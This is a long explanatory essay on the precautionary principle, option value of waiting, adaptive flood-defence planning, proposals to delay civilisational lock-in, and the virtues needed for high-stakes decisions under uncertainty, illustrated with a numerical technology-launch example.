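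In the launch example, maximin selects never launching, which guarantees 40. Suppose nobody has reliable probabilities, experts consider both unsafe states realistic, and people would find anything below 40 unacceptable. Launching could end at 0 and waiting at 35, so the first, third and fourth conditions hold. The case then depends on the second condition, that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Waiting could bring 90 or 85. If the extra points stand for cures for common diseases, people will care about them a great deal, and the core principle gives no reason to renounce the technology. But if life without it is already worth 70, as one adviser might claim, waiting could add at most 20 points, and people might reasonably give those up.

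The choice between launching now and waiting is easier. In Steel's phrasing, the second condition is that the precaution sacrifices very little. Waiting scores at most 10 points lower than launching, and it removes the risk of ending at 0. Anyone who would accept a result of 35 and cares little about losing those 10 points should wait.

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin with the example of someone who can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person should take the New York job, however rare crashes are. Harsanyi thought this absurd, and argued that people who lack probabilities should assign some and maximise expected utility. Under Gardiner's conditions, maximin doesn't apply to this example, because the person knows that crashes are very rare and cares a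 lot about getting the better job.

This defence makes the principle much narrower. Steel objects that the conditions pick out easy decisions, where maximin gives the same answer as many rules it usually conflicts with. They give no guidance on what to do when a precaution is expensive, as it is in most real disputes. Mariam Thalos argues in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that sensible precaution consists of many different practices, such as those used in navigation, that no single rule captures. Gardiner replies that many critics are really disputing whether the conditions hold. That seems right about the climate debate, and it suggests that the core principle is more useful as a list of questions than as a rule for settling hard cases.

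### Extra protection against catastrophic and irreversible harm

Sunstein rejects the strong versions but supports two narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For possible catastrophes, he proposes special precautions against the worst case.

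*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against catastrophe. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to expected costs. Politicians may put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits only much later. Regulators sometimes face uncertainty instead of risk, so they have no probabilities to calculate with.

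The first two reasons concern mistakes, so they do not justify extra caution from an official who has already counted the catastrophe at its full value and is not procrastinating. Adding a margin of safety would count the same harm twice. The third reason still applies to that official. With the probabilities used earlier, launching has an expected value of 90 and waiting 87. An official who doubts those probabilities, and would give up more than 3 points of expected value to avoid the possible catastrophe, should wait. Sunstein's reasons support giving up some expected value, but they do not determine how much.

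### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter principle for the small class of cases that risk ruin. They define ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as a gambler losing everything or a species dying out. Under their principle, people should not go ahead with an activity suspected of risking severe harm to the public at large unless they are nearly certain it is safe.

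They first argue that even a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain if it is taken enough times, and that whatever justifies taking it once also justifies taking it again. They also argue that ruin is an effectively infinite loss because it lasts forever. Any probability of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, so they reject cost-benefit analysis for these cases.

Taleb and colleagues base the case for precaution on whether harm can spread through a whole system, not on its estimated probability. They think ordinary risk management is enough for small-scale nuclear power because they expect the damage from an accident, however terrible, to stay local. They apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and crossbreed, and because farmers grow a few varieties over huge areas. Traditional plant breeders also made mistakes,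 but these usually died out before they could spread.

The argument from repetition is sound if the risk stays the same each time, but the risk may fall as people learn from experience. Suppose the first launch of a new technology carries a 1% risk of ruin and each later launch carries half the risk of the one before. The chance of ever being ruined then stays below 2%, however many launches there are. For a choice that will come only once, the argument is better read as advice about a policy, since a civilisation that accepts each "one-off" risk because it is small will probably accept many.

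One problem with treating every chance of ruin as infinitely bad is that a risk of one in a billion becomes as bad as a risk of one in two, so a decision-maker has no reason to prefer the smaller one. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since life has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. That record suggests that natural variations are safe, but it is weak evidence that an industrial civilisation would be safe if it declined one new technology and kept all its others.

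Their treatment of crops also shows how hard the standard is to meet. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence and found no substantiated difference in health risk between existing genetically modified crops and conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would answer that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. That is true when we know the gun is loaded, but the disagreement about crops is over whether the danger exists at all, and decades of harmless use should count as some evidence that it doesn't.

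### When inaction is also dangerous

The most common objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that precautions can do serious harm too. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein calls the principle incoherent in its strongest forms. Suppose regulators must avoid anything that might cause many deaths. A new drug might have lethal side effects, so they must ban it. But patients might die of the disease without the drug, so they must not ban it.

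Sometimes it is not even clear which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Officials can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether this would save the lake, whether the lake would recover anyway, or whether it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson scored the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5:

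| Option | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Hansson regarded doing nothing as the precautionary choice, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for treating the lake. Some economists prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule. Under that rule, officials should treat the lake, because the largest regret is 5 for treating it and 7 for doing nothing.

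Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that their principle would cause paralysis by limiting it to harms that can spread everywhere. People may keep crossing roads, for example, because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else to die. They also warn against fighting a threat by adding something new to the system, and prefer to remove its cause. On this view, countries worried about warming should cut emissions before they try to dim sunlight. But this advice fails when the threat comes from outside, such as an asteroid, because there is no human activity to cut back.

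Other defenders of the principle say that it applies only to the danger people are currently worried about. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, even though overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this defence because it gives no reason to ignore the resistant bacteria. Claiming that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it does not help either, because imposing a regulation is also an act, and a government that does so may itself cause harm.

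Steel relies instead on proportionality, which requires the response to fit the severity and plausibility of the threat. He splits this into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a preemptive war, the principle could not justify the invasion.

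If precaution means not choosing an option that could end in catastrophe, and only a score of 0 counts as a catastrophe, then in the launch example it rules out launching but allows waiting and renouncing. Waiting scores at most 10 points below the best available result, while renouncing can score as much as 60 below it, so waiting is better on efficiency grounds unless the technology is very likely to be unsafe forever.

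Suppose that a careless rival might launch if the decision-maker does not. All three options could then end at 0, and this version would rule them all out. Steel would look for another version, perhaps one that counts only catastrophes for which there is strong evidence. If the evidence about the rival is weak and the evidence against the technology is strong, the decision-maker can consistently wait. If both are strong, Steel's requirements remove the contradiction but don't settle the choice, so someone has to compare the two dangers.

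### Peterson's inconsistency proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He considered a deliberately weak version: if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other. He proved that even this version conflicts with other conditions that seem reasonable, including that a large enough benefit can exactly make up for some small increase in the risk of catastrophe.

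As a simplified example, suppose officials may weigh a difference in risk against other benefits if it is less than one percentage point, but must avoid the riskier option if the difference is larger.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | modest |
| B | 1.6% | large |
| C | 2.2% | very large |

The officials prefer B to A, because the extra risk is only 0.6 points and the benefits are much larger. They prefer C to B for the same reason. But C is 1.2 points riskier than A, so they must prefer A to C. Their preferences are circular, so whichever option they choose, they prefer another.

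Boyer‐Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replied that Peterson had assumed what defenders of the principle deny, that people can weigh catastrophes against ordinary benefits. Steel objected that without numerical probabilities, nobody can say which benefit would exactly balance an increase in risk. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, showed that the conflict arises even without an exact balance, as long as some benefit at least makes up for the extra risk. A defender could avoid the conflict by refusing all such trade-offs, but few people would go that far. Stefánsson points out that most people support AI research because of benefits such as safer roads and more accurate diagnoses, even when they know that it may raise the risk of catastrophe.

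A defender could also replace the limit on differences with a limit on total risk, and ignore any risk of catastrophe below, say, 1%. This avoids circular preferences but has the same weakness as ignoring tiny probabilities. Two unrelated policies that each carry a 0.6% risk would fall below the limit when assessed separately but exceed it when assessed together. Stefánsson concludes that officials would have to assess everything they will ever consider in a single evaluation, which is impossible.

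*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends the proofs to cases in which people cannot compare all the probabilities or values involved. It also explores a way around these proofs, which is to consider trade-offs before precaution. The first step is to keep every option that is best on at least one reasonable view of the probabilities and values, and the second is to choose among those options using a cautious rule.

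In the launch example, if people agree that the technology has at least a 50% chance of being safe now, the first stage again rules out never launching, and maximin then selects waiting. If they could not agree on any minimum chance, all three options would survive the first stage, and maximin would select never launching. The method limits the damage excessive caution can do, as long as people agree on something about the probabilities.

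In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak recommends that governments instead replace the strong principle with her risk-weighted rule, using the most cautious attitude to risk that is reasonable. They would accept expensive measures to avoid even a fairly small risk of disaster, but would still weigh the costs. Her rule is more precise than most precautionary principles, and it avoids Peterson's circle because it gives every option a single score. However, it needs probabilities, which people often lack when they appeal to precaution.

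### Who has to prove what

The Wingspread statement and Taleb and colleagues' principle assign the burden of proof explicitly. In the other versions, the burden follows from what someone must establish before the principle applies.

| Version | What has to be shown, and by whom |
|---|---|
| Rio | Critics need not prove harm conclusively, but supporters of a measure must show that it is cost-effective |
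| Wingspread | Proponents of the activity must show that it is safe |
| Gardiner | Supporters of precaution must show that all four conditions hold |
| Sunstein | Regulators must show that extra protection is worth its cost |
| Steel | Supporters of a precaution must show that their own standard does not count against it |
| Taleb and colleagues | Once there is a suspected risk of harm on a global scale, proponents must show safety with near-certainty |

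The burden of proof determines whether a technology can be used while nobody knows if it is safe. If only widespread use can reveal a harm, as in Collingridge's dilemma, a company cannot prove safety beforehand, and a demand for near-certainty amounts to a permanent ban. If critics have to prove harm instead, they can do so only after it has happened. Since neither rule is neutral, it makes sense to put a heavier burden on proponents when a mistake would be irreversible than when people could correct it.

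### Which threats are realistic?

The mere possibility of catastrophe is too low a standard for justifying precaution, since almost any action, including a precaution, could conceivably lead to one. Ignoring threats below a fixed probability does not work when no probabilities are available. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging the plausibility of a threat the way scientists judge a new hypothesis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tests include whether the hypothesis fits with what scientists already know, whether it explains anything and whether there are precedents or analogies.

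The threat from chlorofluorocarbons would have passed such a test in 1974, when chemists described how chlorine from these gases could destroy ozone, although nobody discovered the hole over Antarctica until 1985. The test does not protect against dangers that nobody has imagined, and it is hardest to apply to a technology without precedent, where experts may disagree about the mechanism.

In a 1979 book on ethics for a technological age, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts conflict, the pessimistic one should prevail, an approach he called a "heuristic of fear." He thought people may gamble with their own interests but have no right to stake the existence of humanity. Society loses some benefits if it acts on a mistaken pessimistic forecast, but it may lose everything if it acts on a mistaken optimistic one.

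John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that discounting evidence on one side would gradually distort people's beliefs and hold back science. The usual reply is that scientists and regulators have different aims. Scientists can still report a 90% chance that the technology in the launch example is safe, while officials plan as if the chance were 80%. If the remaining 20% is split equally between the two unsafe states, waiting scores 84 and launching scores 80, so the officials wait. This avoids corrupting the research as long as the officials publish both figures and explain why they differ.

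Jonas's rule works only when the pessimistic forecasts all favor the same choice. One expert may predict that a new technology will cause a catastrophe, while another predicts a pandemic that only this technology could stop. The rule does not help officials choose between these forecasts, so they have to judge which has better evidence.

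## When is it better to wait or to proceed in reversible steps?

Officials who cannot judge between two forecasts may be able to learn more before they act, provided they have not already done something irreversible. Economists worked out how to value this chance in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, considered projects that destroy a natural area. A government that builds on a wild valley today cannot use what it learns next year about the valley's value. If it leaves the valley alone, it can still build later.

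Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses this asymmetry when it replaces uncertain future benefits with their average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that generations of analysts, Fisher among them, did exactly that. The missing amount is called quasi-option value, and it is the difference between two ways of postponing a decision:

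quasi-option value = expected value of waiting and learning − expected value of waiting without learning

Suppose that in the launch example there is an 80% chance that the technology is safe now, a 10% chance that it needs more work and a 10% chance that it can never be safe. Someone who has waited can still launch, which yields 90 if the technology was already safe, 85 if it needed more work and 0 if it can never be safe. They can also give up, which yields 35 in every case. If they have learned nothing while waiting, launching is better on average. If they have learned which case they are in, they launch in the first two and give up in the third.

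| Course of action | S: safe now (80%) | W: safe after more work (10%) | U: never safe (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, then launch without learning the state | 90 | 85 | 0 | 80.5 |
| Wait, learn the state, then decide | 90 | 85 | 35 | 84 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Waiting and learning is worth 4 points more than launching now. Half a point of this is the net gain from giving engineers time for safety work. On average, that work adds 8.5 points by rescuing the technology in W, but the delay loses 8 points in S. The other 3.5 points are the quasi-option value, which comes entirely from U, the only state in which the news changes what the decision-maker does.

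Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, used "option value" to mean all 4 points. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) builds on later work to show that they differ whenever postponing brings a gain or loss apart from what people learn, as it does here.

Waiting can be the worse choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. With the earlier probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, waiting scores 85.25 without learning and 87 with it, so information adds 1.75 points to the value of waiting. But launching at once scores 90, so the decision-maker should launch without waiting for the information. Traeger gives the example of an investment that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing today earns 1 on average. An investor who waits a year can avoid the failures and earn an average of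 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Those earnings arrive a year later, so waiting is better only if the delay reduces their value by less than a third.

### What has to be true for waiting to help

The most obvious condition for waiting is that somebody learns something in the meantime. Fisher writes that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because the decision-maker is free to postpone. The launch example is a partial exception, since the safety work has some value by itself. Still, most of the benefit disappears if nobody pays for the research, so a government gains very little by announcing a delay and then funding no tests.

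The decision also has to respond to what people learn. Suppose the tests catch every technology that can never be safe, but sometimes condemn one that could be. Each such mistake lowers the result from 90 or 85 to 35. If the tests make this mistake more than one time in 14, the decision-maker would do better to ignore them and launch anyway, so the information is worth nothing. Even excellent tests are worth nothing if the decision-maker has privately resolved to launch whatever the results.

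Finally, the delay must not close the options it is meant to protect. A rival may act first, the experts may move to other work, or there may no longer be enough time to carry out one of the options. The last risk is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens on the day it becomes too late.

### When both courses are hard to reverse

In climate policy, both acting and waiting have irreversible consequences, so waiting is not clearly the cautious choice. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so emissions today may cause damage that later cuts cannot repair. But a power company that scraps its coal plants cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason both to emit less now and to spend less now on equipment that may prove unnecessary. Kolstad (1996) examines this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in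 stock externalities*.

Suppose warming is equally likely to be severe or mild, and refitting a country's power plants costs 10, now or later. If the country waits and warming is mild, it pays nothing. If warming is severe, it pays for the refit and for the damage that the delay has made permanent. If that damage costs 6, waiting costs 0.5 × (10 + 6) = 8 on average, so the country should wait. If the damage costs 14, waiting costs 12 on average, so the country should refit now.

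Both sides of the climate debate can therefore appeal to option value, but neither can make a strong case without estimating the loss the other side fears. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents, as with spending on single-use equipment such as a fishing fleet.

Giving up a technology can also be irreversible. A country that closes its laboratories loses engineers and suppliers, and 20 years later it may no longer be able to build what it gave up. In such a case, keeping the option open means paying for research that may never lead to a launch.

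### Trying something on a small scale

Most discussions of waiting assume an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need changing when a developer can build on part of the land. Partial steps matter a great deal for new technologies, because some dangers show up only in use.

Suppose the decision-maker lets a tenth of the population use the technology during the waiting period. If it is safe, that tenth avoids the delay and the overall result is 91. If it is unsafe, that tenth suffers the catastrophe and everyone else gets the same result as if everyone had waited, so the overall result is 76.5 in W and 31.5 in U. With probabilities of 80% for safe, 10% for W and 10% for U, the trial scores 83.6, slightly below the 84 for waiting and testing in the laboratory.

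The trial becomes better than waiting if laboratory tests miss more than about 11% of technologies that can never be safe, as long as the trial itself always reveals the danger. Each percentage point added to the miss rate lowers the score for waiting by 0.035. A trial partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, that people learn about a technology's harms only when it is too late to control it, but it raises the problem of who would agree to live in the trial region.

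The value of a trial depends on whether any harm can be contained within the trial region. If the harm spreads, the trial ends at 0 in both unsafe states and scores 72.8. That is worse than launching everywhere at once, because the decision-maker runs the full risk and still delays most of the benefit. A small first step is reversible only if its effects stay small, so a trial of a new drug is a reasonable way to learn, but a trial release of a self-spreading organism may not be.

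### Plans with prepared switches

Engineers who protect low-lying land from the sea have turned these ideas into a planning method. They don't know how fast the sea will rise, and they can't build a barrier in small reversible pieces, but they can choose the order and timing of the work. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) recommends that planners set a long-term aim, commit only to short-term actions, and prepare a framework for choosing later ones.

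In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) define an "adaptation tipping point" as the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objectives. A dike, for example, may be adequate until the sea rises by half a metre. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like the lines on a metro map, with stations where they can change from one to another. They also choose signposts to monitor and triggers, which are the readings at which they will switch.

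The Thames Estuary 2100 plan protects London in this way. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check indicators such as sea level, the number of homes at risk and the condition of the defences every five years, and revise the plan every ten. In the first full revision, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency brought forward the deadline for improving the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding how to replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040.

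The agency had originally favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When it reviewed the economics for the revision, it found that all the options had become closer in cost and benefit, so it kept them all open, including flood storage and a barrier at a third site. It will reassess them by 2030.

Planners can keep their options open only while there is still time to plan and build the replacement before it is needed. The plan assumes a new barrier by 2070. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, relays an August 2026 Financial Times report that senior officials now expect to need one between 2050 and 2060, because frequent use is wearing out the gates. Construction could take up to 30 years. If it takes that long, a barrier needed by 2070 requires a decision by 2040, one needed by 2060 requires a decision by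 2030, and the deadline for one needed by 2050 passed in 2020.

The monitoring did work, in that barrier closures are a good signpost. Engineers want no more than about 50 a year on average, to leave time for maintenance, and Rosanes reports that annual closures may reach that number by 2035. Keeping options open also takes work. A possible barrier site is lost if someone builds houses on it, and Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that the agency has intervened in planning applications near the existing barrier.

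Dutch planners take a similar approach. The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* describes keeping several strategies ready so the country can switch quickly, while remembering that the last set of major sea defences took decades to complete. A group of experts from the weather service, research institutes and government agencies looks for new findings and advises the official in charge every year. According to the Delta Programme, the group's warning that the sea might be rising faster led a minister to start a long-term research programme in 2019.

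In September 2026 that official, Delta Commissioner Co Verdaas, presented a six-year reassessment. IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* quotes his conclusion that traditional engineering can no longer protect the country from all climate damage, and that annual spending on water must double. In the method's terms, a whole family of measures is approaching its tipping point. The monitoring succeeded in detecting this, but it does not provide the money needed to respond.

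Flood planners have a great advantage over people facing most critical choices, because the sea rises over decades and anyone can measure it. A planned change of course works only if the warning leaves enough time to make it, and a new weapon or pathogen may give no such warning. People can still prepare for these cases by estimating beforehand how long each response would take and starting with the slow ones.

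### A long reflection

Some writers want humanity to postpone its largest irreversible decisions until it has thought much harder about what it wants. Toby Ord made the best-known version of this proposal in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. Ord imagines that humanity first reduces the risk of existential catastrophe to a very low level. It can then take its time to consider which possible future would be best, a stage Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only afterwards try to bring that future about.

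The essay *For A Deep Reflection* defends the idea by imagining what earlier societies would have done with the power to settle other stars. A few hundred years ago they might have taken slavery with them, and 60 years ago segregation. People today might take factory farming. The present generation is unlikely to be the first to have made no serious moral mistakes.

The essay also argues that small differences in theory can lead to enormous differences in outcome. For example, a trillion people might each have a life barely worth living, with a welfare of 1. Under totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, this population has a value of plus one trillion. Under a critical-level view, which adds up how far each life is above or below a threshold, its value is minus two trillion if the threshold is 3. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether a civilisation that filled the galaxy with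 such people would have done something wonderful or terrible.

This is quasi-option value on the largest possible scale, so the same conditions apply, including that people must learn something by reflecting. A reader who commented on the essay doubts that they would. Any step in an argument may be wrong, and people who never test their conclusions against experience don't discover the mistake. If each step is 95% reliable, a 20-step argument is sound only about 36% of the time. The reader would rather combine reflection with expansion and learn from the results.

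Untested reasoning is dangerous, but we can test ideas without settling the galaxy. Different communities on Earth could live by different ideas and compare their experiences, and most of what they did could be undone. Expansion into space is a poor experiment because nobody could recall the settlers if it went badly.

Nobody has proposed a precise length for the reflection. Ord has explained that it was never meant as an exact plan, and the essay accepts that freezing progress for a thousand years is unrealistic. It suggests that AI could soon do as much intellectual work in a few years as people could do in a thousand, so much less would be lost by waiting. But people would then have to decide how much to trust the AI's moral conclusions, and the values its developers gave it could influence the result before the reflection had begun.

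### Delaying lock-in and making institutions temporary

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill suggests smaller measures with the same aim. Some would delay particular decisions that could lock in the course of civilisation, and others would make new commitments expire. He presents these as ideas that need more research, some of which may turn out to do harm.

Decisions about space are in the first group. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed resources elsewhere in the solar system could turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority without fighting anyone. MacAskill suggests restricting such claims by treaty or custom. The restrictions could start only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. New space laws could also require international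 agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system to acquire resources.

A clause like that might meet little resistance today, because hardly anyone expects to want those resources soon. It may also be weak for the same reason, since a government that gives up nothing by accepting a rule may drop it once following it requires a sacrifice. MacAskill hopes that an early rule will at least be the starting point when countries begin to negotiate seriously.

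Under the proposal for temporary commitments, major new laws and institutions would lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorised them. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that no society can make a perpetual constitution and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. The framers of the American constitution did not include such a limit. MacAskill adds that if AI greatly speeds up change, 20 years might be far too long, so a law could instead expire once computers have done a certain amount of work.

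Intelsat, the organisation that created the first global network of communications satellites, is MacAskill's main example of success. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating a permanent version five years later, which came into force after another four years. The temporary first arrangement made countries other than the United States more willing to join. But Intelsat managed satellites and its members could leave, whereas an institution with its own army, or with sole control of the most advanced AI, might be able to reauthorise itself whatever its members wanted.

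An expiry date is less useful the more likely the institution is to ignore it. In the earlier example, a world government's protection against extinction was worth 1 point, while its permanent controls did 5 points of harm. If the government is meant to dissolve itself once the danger has passed, and a few decades of its controls do almost no harm on this scale, it is worth having only if the chance that it refuses to dissolve is below about 20%. An expiry date can make an institution worth having when it otherwise wouldn't be, but only if somebody outside the institution can enforce it.

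### What can go wrong during a delay

The most familiar problem with waiting is that a competitor may act first. In the launch example, suppose a careless rival might launch while the decision-maker waits, with the same result as if the decision-maker had launched. Waiting then loses nothing, because launching now scores 80 and waiting scores between 80 and 84, depending on how likely the rival is to launch first. Competition is a reason to hurry only if the rival's launch would be worse. If a safe technology would yield 70 instead of 100 when the rival launches it, the rival's launch scores 56, and waiting is better only while the chance of that launch is below one in seven.

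Each side can make this calculation about the other, so both may rush. MacAskill compares a race to build more advanced AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Cooperation is easier if each side can see what the other is doing and respond, and Forethought's essay argues that large countries would find it hard to hide such an effort from each other's spies. Detecting it helps only if the side that falls behind has time to catch up. Alternatively, one country or coalition could gain a big enough lead to slow down without being overtaken, but this could give it enormous power.

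Delaying a medical technology also means that people die whom it could have saved. If waiting lost more than 15 points in S instead of 10, launching would be the better choice. Unrelated disasters count as well, if the technology would prevent them. With a 1% annual risk of a catastrophe that only the technology could stop, the score for waiting five years falls from 84 to just under 80. Dangers that would exist in either case are no reason to hurry. Ord proposes reducing the risks before a long reflection, so that humanity can safely take the time for it.

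A pause may never end. The officials who run it gain an interest in continuing it, and the companies and experts who might have argued for ending it turn to other work. In the launch example, if there is more than about an 8% chance that a technology found to be safe will still not be launched, launching now is better than waiting. To reduce this risk, a pause could lapse on a set date unless a legislature votes to renew it, and the law could list in advance the test results that would end it early. But an automatic end also gives developers a reason to wait out the pause without doing any safety work, so it makes sense to require that work too.

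Later decision-makers may also be worse than the present ones. They might be less democratic, or have come to accept things that people today would find appalling. The measures that make a long reflection possible could even cause this, if preventing disasters took so much surveillance and policing that nobody felt free to question the official view. For this reason, MacAskill lists preventing autocracy among the main ways to keep options open.

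Most people now think their ancestors were wrong about slavery and the treatment of women, which gives some reason to trust later generations. This reason is weak, because each generation tends to judge progress by how closely others approach its own opinions. But distrusting later generations is no better a guide. A king in 1600 who feared his successors would abandon the true religion had the same reason to make his views permanent as people who distrust later generations have today, and almost everyone now is glad he could not.

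## What virtues do such choices ask of people and institutions?

Whether a delay helps depends on who makes the decision when it ends. Rules also depend on the people who use them. The rules give different answers in the launch example, so someone has to judge which one suits the case. A higher rule for choosing between them wouldn't settle the dispute, because people would disagree about that rule too.

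Someone who has settled on a rule still has to decide which possible states of the world to list, whose probabilities to take seriously and what counts as a catastrophe. Any of these choices can change the recommendation, and an official determined to launch can usually find respectable assumptions that favour it. Some writers have therefore turned from rules to the character of the people who apply them. Sandberg doubts that anyone will find a convenient rule for ranking existential risks. People will have to weigh different kinds of evidence, work with others who disagree and act anyway, which sounds to Sandberg a lot like practical wisdom.

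A virtue is an excellent trait of character that involves more than habit. An honest person, for example, avoids lying, but also notices when a true statement would mislead and feels uncomfortable making it. Virtue ethicists regard such traits as the foundation of morality. Other people can value them simply because they tend to produce good results, and that claim is easier to test.

### Five virtues in real decisions

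Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis, is the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it. It affects which options people consider, before any rule can rank them. When American officials discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, they carefully discussed the form of their response and chose a naval blockade. But *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts the psychologist Clark McCauley's argument that they had agreed very quickly on a military response. Practical wisdom would have meant considering whether to use force as carefully as how to use it.

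Intellectual humility is a readiness to admit that one may be wrong and to look for the mistake. In 1961 President Kennedy approved an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, which failed badly. Schafer and Crichlow (2010), in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, describe how he took the blame in public and then changed how his administration made decisions. He assigned some advisers to challenge assumptions, brought in outside experts and stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely.

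Courage is a willingness to do what seems right despite danger or personal loss. While Kennedy's advisers were planning the Bay of Pigs invasion, they quickly silenced the one person who tried to disagree. A second objector might have been enough to reopen the discussion. People also need courage to stop deliberating and act, since they could always commission another study.

Patience is a willingness to give up something now for a benefit much later. In 1866, when British politicians feared the country would run out of cheap coal, John Stuart Mill urged Parliament to pay off more of the national debt while the coal lasted. The forecast was wrong, and Britain eventually left much of its coal in the ground, but a smaller debt would still have been useful to later generations.

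Restraint means not using a power simply because one has it. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. A more restrained person might have wondered why nobody else had done it, or at least consulted the neighbours before releasing them.

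### Can a civilisation have virtues?

In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, Toby Ord (2020) describes humanity's character as if it were one person. A typical species lasts about a million years, so humanity, at 200,000 years old, is roughly an adolescent. Ord calculates that on this scale a four-year election cycle is like four hours of a person's life, so a politician who plans three elections ahead is thinking about the next half a day. He calls such impatience and imprudence civilizational vices, and argues that they have become dangerous because humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom.

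A claim of this kind can mean two things. On a summative account, a group has a virtue if most of its members, or those who run it, have it. Plato thought a state was wise when its ruling class was wise. On a non-summative account, a group can have a virtue that its members lack. For example, individual scientists may be vain and cling to their own theories, but the scientific community can still correct its errors if rivals check each other's results.

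Philosophers who accept the non-summative account disagree about what a group needs in order to have virtues. Donald Beggs thinks the group need only behave well consistently. Miranda Fricker thinks its members must also jointly commit to a good end. A market that makes everyone richer, although each trader cares only about profit, is virtuous by Beggs's standard but not by Fricker's. Neither standard requires the group to have feelings. People can sensibly call a company transparent or callous because of how its staff and procedures work together, even if critics are right that it cannot feel guilt and so has no conscience.

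Fricker's requirement matters when circumstances change. Two countries that avoid war only because each fears the other's missiles may not stay peaceful if one of them develops a reliable defence. Peace is more likely to last if both are committed to settling disputes without violence. Sandberg likewise does not count peace under a totalitarian government or through mutual terror as the virtue of peace.

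Sandberg argues that a civilisation can have virtues if its institutions let it deliberate and act together, and if its members have some idea of what it would mean for it to flourish. Civilisations have differed in what looks like character. The Vikings settled new lands opportunistically, the Greeks planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire expanded mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbours. These differences would deserve neither praise nor blame if general laws fixed how every society behaves, but small groups have sometimes shaped institutions that affect the whole world, as at the 1944 conference that created the International Monetary Fund.

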